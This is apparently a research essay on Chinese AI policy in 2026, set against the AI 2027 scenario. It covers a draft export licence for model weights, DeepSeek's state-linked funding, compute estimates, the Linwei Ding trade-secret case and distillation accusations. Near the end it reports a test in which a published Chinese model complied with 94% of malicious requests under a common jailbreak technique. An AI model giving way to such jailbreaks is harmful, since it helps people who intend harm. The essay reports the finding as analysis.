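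Webster also says companies may close their models for business reasons before any official asks them to. He thinks Alibaba withheld its most powerful Qwen 3.6 model for such reasons. When Alibaba resumed publishing its largest models, it followed Moonshot in asking outside companies that host them for a share of the revenue. Revenue sharing gives developers another reason to keep publishing.

He doesn't discuss the trigger that matters most in the takeoff scenarios, a model that greatly speeds up AI research. He is also wary of the search for a coming crackdown, which he compares to the years American scholars spent asking when China would become a democracy. His warning also applies to scenario writers, who may expect secrecy because of how they imagine Chinese leaders think about AI. But the July talks show that this expectation has some basis in what officials were considering.

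### A licence compared with nationalisation

In AI 2027, the General Secretary begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. Real officials were meeting the companies about export limits at almost the same time, so the scenario closely predicted when Beijing would start to treat its best models as a security matter. The scenario's hawks give general warnings about losing the race, whereas the sources in the Reuters report cited a particular American model, Mythos, and what it could do to Chinese software.

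Nationalisation in AI 2027 merges the companies and pools their chips and weights, whereas an export licence leaves Moonshot and DeepSeek as competitors with their own owners, plans, chips and weights. Each company also still makes the first decision about whether to release a model, because the draft lets the ministry stop a release but not order one.

A licence would, however, let Beijing close China's models without merging any companies. If the ministry ended automatic licensing, it could hold back the weights of every Chinese developer at once. The fact that Chinese companies remain independent is therefore weaker evidence that their models will stay open than it was before October. A licence is also easier to reverse than a merger, so Beijing could refuse one model and approve the next.

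The draft would do much less than the CDZ to preserve a research lead, because it leaves API access open. In the earlier example of a model that doubles research speed, blocking export of the weights but not API access would have denied other laboratories only half of the benefit. If Beijing came to see a model as decisive for research, it would have to restrict API access too, as Washington did with Fable and Mythos in June.

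The rule would also give Beijing little information about a model that nobody plans to export. A company that keeps its best system for its own researchers transfers nothing abroad, so it has nothing to register and needs no licence. In AI 2027, the government knows what DeepCent has because it runs the project. Under the October draft, officials would have to find out about a secret research model in some other way, such as through private meetings like those held in the summer.

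## Signs of merger and of theft in Chinese AI so far

By late 2026 Beijing had not merged China's AI companies. State investors had put money into DeepSeek, and the government had forced Meta to give up Manus, a maker of AI agents, but both remained separate companies with many rivals. An American jury has convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets for China's benefit, and American companies accuse several Chinese developers of distilling their models. But no state theft of a leading model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed.

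### More developers, and more state money

The number of Chinese developers has grown since AI 2027 came out. The release record covers eight of them, and Anthropic refers to 13 top Chinese laboratories. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three large companies from other industries are now building language models from scratch, as if Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash had decided to compete with OpenAI. They appear to be the game developer miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan.

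Engineers are also leaving large companies to start new ones. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, lists two cases from one quiet week in October. A former core engineer on Tencent's Hunyuan models was raising money for a start-up at a target valuation of several hundred million dollars, and a former ByteDance intern had founded a laboratory worth $200 million. In AI 2027, researchers are instead moving into one guarded site by this time.

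DeepSeek's finances come closest to a sign of nationalisation. The company first took outside money in 2026, in two rounds. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026) describes the first, in which founder Liang Wenfeng was the largest investor. 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, gives details of the second. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* adds figures from company registration records.

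| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | About 50 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
| Largest investors | Liang (20 billion), Tencent (10 billion), the battery maker CATL (5 billion) | Tencent and CATL (about 10 billion each) |
| State investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% |
| Valuation of DeepSeek | $52–59 billion | $91.7 billion |

The state investors in the second round include China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life. Their 27% is a share of the new money, however, and not of the company. According to Yicai Global, the partnership that holds all the second-round investments owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. The state's part of that is

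0.27 × 17.3% ≈ 4.7%.

The national AI fund's stake from the first round adds a fraction of a percentage point, so state investors own about 5% of DeepSeek.

Voting rights may matter more than the size of the stake. In the first round, every outside investor except the national AI fund had to invest through an entity that Liang holds, give up its voting rights and keep its shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. 智东西 reports no such terms for the second round, so the new state investors may have more influence than the first-round investors. A government can also influence a company without owning any of it, as the export talks in the summer showed. But the rise from 2% to 27% within a year is still worth watching, because a third round on the same pattern would make state institutions the main source of DeepSeek's new money.

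The reason for DeepSeek's second funding round is evidence against a merger. DeepSeek doubled its target partly because chips were becoming more expensive. During the four months of fundraising, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times what buyers in most countries pay. In AI 2027, the state sends more than 80% of new chips to one site, whereas DeepSeek, one of China's best laboratories, has to raise billions from investors to bid against other buyers for servers.

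Companies are also investing in one another. Tencent, which develops its own models, has put 20 billion yuan into DeepSeek, and Meituan, which is building a competing model, invested in the second round. Such stakes could make a later merger easier, but for now they are small. DeepSeek itself has hired the state-backed bank CITIC Securities to prepare a possible stock market listing in Shanghai.

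### Control over what leaves the country

Beijing has intervened most firmly when AI companies, researchers or technology were about to leave China. Manus was founded by Chinese engineers and had moved its headquarters to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Manus's two co-founders could not leave China while officials reviewed the sale. Beijing then forced Meta to unwind the purchase.

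The government then left Manus's engineers to compete, which is more informative than the order itself. Peng reports that Manus raised more than $500 million in its first round after the split, reopened its Beijing office and began hiring heavily. A government assembling a national project would have had an obvious opportunity to put the engineers in it, or to hand them to a favoured company.

Reported travel limits fit the same pattern. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. These limits keep knowledge in China, as the guarded housing in AI 2027 does. But they don't move researchers between companies or stop a DeepSeek engineer from taking a job at Moonshot.

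The government has also told companies which chips to buy. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop ordering an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Two months later, Reuters reported that state-funded data centres would have to use Chinese chips. The aim is to create customers for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. This policy is almost the reverse of the one in AI 2027, where the state takes as much compute as it can, from any source, for one project. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would be unlikely to refuse usable chips.

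The draft export rule would similarly let officials stop model weights from leaving the country. None of these measures requires a merger, but they could prepare for one, since a state that keeps its researchers and companies at home can combine them later.

### China's share of compute, and its largest sites

AI 2027's estimate of China's compute has held up well. 商傳媒's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on an analysis by Epoch AI, puts China at about 10% of the world's AI compute, close to the scenario's 12% for mid-2026. China's share of AI chips is larger, at 18%, but many of those chips are less powerful.

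| Estimate | What it measures | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, mid-2026 | AI compute | 12% | Not stated |
| AI 2027, August 2027 | AI compute | 10% | 70% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | AI compute acquired since 2022 | About 10% | 72% |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Performance of known AI clusters | 15% | About 75% |
| Wu Hequan, September 2026 | Computing capacity | 21% | 46% |

These estimates measure different things, so Epoch AI's estimates of 15% in 2025 and 10% in 2026 don't show that China's share fell by a third. The highest figure comes from Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, quoted in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026). It seems to include ordinary computing as well as AI chips.

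The gap is probably growing. The United States acquired 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, more than its share of the existing stock. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's output of AI compute could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

Smuggling makes all such estimates less certain. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 90,000 H100 equivalents at an assumed $35,000 each. AI 2027 assumed five times as many smuggled chips, 450,000, in a single year, but Malaysia is only one possible route.

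The scenario was much less accurate about where the chips would be. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images and used the amount of heat the units could remove to estimate how much electricity the computers could use. They then estimated which Huawei chips were available when each building opened, and calculated that the site had the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips in operation, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000.

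In AI 2027, the CDZ has 40% of China's AI compute by February 2027. If China had only the 3 million H100-equivalents it had in the middle of 2026, that would be

0.4 × 3 million = 1.2 million,

or about 15 times as much as Horinger. It would be roughly the size of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that Cottier and Bye rank as the largest in the world. They expect Horinger to remain far behind it until at least 2028.

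They found only two Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, one of which belongs to a different company, VNET. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, likewise counts three Chinese sites among the world's 60 largest. Three sites of Horinger's size would have about 240,000 H100-equivalents, or 8% of the scenario's national total. Huawei's main AI chip is the Ascend 910C, and by August Horinger had received only about 11% of all those Huawei had made available.

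A hidden CDZ is unlikely but possible. The site in the scenario would need more than a gigawatt of electricity and enormous cooling equipment, which would be hard to conceal from satellites. But Cottier and Bye searched only the major Chinese data centre hubs, not every power station in the country. A project could also spread its chips across many ordinary-looking buildings, though this would slow training somewhat.

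The nearest thing to pooled compute is a national network to link data centres across China. Li reports that the government made it one of six priority networks in its plan for 2026 to 2030. Such a network would help customers find spare capacity, which would support many developers rather than one. But it could also help officials find and redirect chips in an emergency.

### What a merger would gain

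Chinese companies still have the reason to merge described in AI 2027. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, but that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. He thinks the American laboratory therefore does research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. Cotra's formula gives the same result (√3.5 ≈ 1.9).

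If four equal Chinese laboratories pooled their chips, the merged laboratory would have about 1.14 times (4 / 3.5) the compute of the leading American one. By the same formula, it would do research about 7% faster. China could therefore eliminate its disadvantage against any single American company without any new chips, as long as its models were as good and the American companies stayed separate.

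The calculation leaves out the drawbacks of a merger. The four laboratories would stop trying different ideas in parallel, their founders might leave, and they would have fewer chips for paying customers. As long as AI speeds up research only modestly, these drawbacks could easily outweigh a few months of progress. A government that expected an intelligence explosion would give them less weight, so the absence of a merger is some evidence that Beijing doesn't expect an explosion soon.

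### Is China racing to superintelligence?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China doesn't yet seem set on racing. At least in public, Chinese leaders aren't obviously talking or acting as if they were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Neither country has the level of secrecy and technology control that the nuclear arms race produced. The paper quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concludes that "US-associated actors" built and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. Some of those actors are technology companies, which gain from policies that favour speed.

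They also doubt that Washington has consistently raced, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips. Their main worry is that if American officials act as though China is racing, China may feel it has to race, and a race would encourage secrecy on both sides.

Anthropic disagrees, saying the Communist Party is "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power. It points to tens of billions of dollars in state spending on AI and chips, and to Chinese military strategists who see AI as the way to overtake the American armed forces. According to Anthropic, the army is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of drones. But Anthropic warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, and it expects the contest for advantage to continue.

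Much of the disagreement is therefore about what China is trying to win. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of the limits they face and partly because of Beijing's priorities. A government can want the best factories, the most foreign users and a stronger army without believing that one superintelligent system would decide the whole competition. Anthropic's evidence shows strong Chinese ambition in AI generally, but it is little help in judging whether China's leaders expect a takeoff, the belief that drives them in AI 2027.

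The spread of China's chips supports Rendall and colleagues, but less strongly than it might, because a country that wanted to race but lacked the chips might look much the same from outside. Its companies would still have to serve customers to survive. The refusal to buy some Nvidia chips is better evidence because it was a choice. The October export draft weakens their point about technology controls, although its automatic licences for open releases are hard to reconcile with an arms race.

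Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay by Dan Wang, puts the American lead at six to nine months. If China's leaders had decided to race from behind, they would have good reasons not to announce it, so public evidence might not show the decision.

### Stolen weights

Stolen weights, stolen research secrets and distillation differ in what the copier gets, how quickly it gets it and how good the evidence for each is. Takeoff scenarios tend to treat them as one problem, as does Parrack when he warns that any of them could let China erase much or all of the American lead "overnight".

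| | What the copier gets | Best documented case | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The complete model, including one never released | None confirmed | A risk that security researchers expect |
| Stolen trade secrets | Designs or methods, which it must still put into practice | Google files taken by Linwei Ding | Criminal conviction in January 2026 |
| Distillation | Some abilities of a model that it can query | Anthropic's accusations against three Chinese developers | Allegations based on company records |

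No state appears to have been publicly caught stealing a leading model's weights, though the evidence is indirect. Parrack, writing in late October 2026, had good reason to cite such a theft if one were known, but he discusses it only as a danger. He refers to a 2024 RAND study and says the leading laboratories are still not on track to protect themselves against a state. Anthropic's May paper doesn't describe one either.

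A theft might also stay secret, because the victim might not notice it or might tell only its government. The published Chinese models are slightly reassuring, because anyone can examine their weights, which would make releasing a stolen American model risky. But outsiders can't examine a model running inside a Chinese military laboratory.

In AI 2027, China deliberately delays stealing a model until February 2027, when it takes Agent-2. The lack of a confirmed theft by December 2026 is what we would expect if China were following that strategy.

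### Stolen trade secrets

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, he took thousands of pages of confidential files in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded.

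The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. Such designs could help a country that has to build its own chips and connect many weak ones. The files are not model weights and wouldn't let anyone run a Google model.

The jury rejected the argument by Ding's lawyers that documents open to thousands of Google employees could not be trade secrets. To convict him of economic espionage, it had to find that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controls. Prosecutors pointed to his application to a government talent programme, in which he wrote of helping China build computing infrastructure as good as any abroad. Chinese intelligence recruits or directs the spies in AI 2027, but the verdict doesn't show that it recruited Ding or ordered his theft.

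The case fits Aschenbrenner's warning, written after the theft, that a single employee could steal valuable secrets. It gives less support to his claim that someone could pass on the key ideas in an hour-long call, because Ding took many detailed engineering documents, which suggests he thought the details mattered.

### Distillation

Distillation is the most common accusation and the hardest to assess. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models' outputs, and it repeated the charge in a memo to a congressional committee in February 2026. Later that month, in a post on distillation attacks, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

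Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the company that American politicians mention most often, accounted for less than 1% of the total.

DeepSeek has partly answered the accusation about OpenAI. In the version of its R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025, it said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs. It said its base model had learned from ordinary web pages, some of which contained text generated by OpenAI's models, so the model could have picked up some of their abilities indirectly. This is plausible because the web contains a lot of such text. That also makes distillation hard to prove from a model's behaviour alone, since a Chinese model that writes like ChatGPT may have learned from text that ChatGPT's users posted online.

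Account records are better evidence, since they show who asked for the outputs. But Anthropic and OpenAI presented their findings in a blog post and a memo, so no defence lawyer could challenge them, whereas Ding's lawyer could challenge the evidence against him. Even accurate records would show only that a company collected the outputs, not how much the outputs improved its models.

A rough calculation shows why experts disagree about that. If each of the 16 million answers were 2,000 tokens long, they would total 32 billion tokens. A large model trains on tens of trillions, so the answers would be about a thousandth of its training data. By that measure, distillation can't explain how Chinese companies build good models. But developers would use the answers in post-training, where much smaller sets of well-chosen examples can have large effects, and Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains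 to that stage. Distillation most likely saves Chinese companies time and experiments without replacing their own research.

Distillation is also more limited than theft, because a copier can learn only from models it can query, and only the abilities those models show. A developer couldn't distill Agent-2, for example, because OpenBrain never releases it. If American companies keep their best research models in-house near AGI, a Chinese developer that has relied on distillation would have to do more of its own research, go without comparable models or turn to theft.

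### How copying affects release

When a developer publishes a model that it built partly by distillation, the copied abilities spread to other developers. Suppose an American company sells access to a strong model, and a Chinese company trains its own model on that model's answers and then publishes the weights. The American company can stop further copying from its own servers by closing the accounts it catches, but it can't remove what the Chinese model has already learned. Other developers can train the Chinese model further or use its outputs to train their own models, and licences like R1's explicitly allow this.

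A published model distilled from another largely lacks the original's safeguards, because it has only the refusals its own developer trained into it. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which a 2025 version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common technique for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. The test doesn't show that distillation caused the difference, since a developer can train its own refusals whatever data it used. But only three of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by last year, so users often can't tell how well a developer has replaced the missing safeguards.

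When Chinese companies publish their models, some of the benefit also returns to Americans. A small American laboratory that isn't allowed to train on Claude's answers can build on a Chinese model that did, and on any improvements the Chinese company made. The companies that paid for the original research lose the most, which gives them one more reason to keep their best models in-house.

Someone who stole a model's weights would normally have reason to keep the theft secret. A developer that distilled another company's model doesn't need to hide the result, because nobody can easily prove where a model's abilities came from, and the developer is still behind the company it copied. The copying that American companies have alleged so far is therefore compatible with open release.
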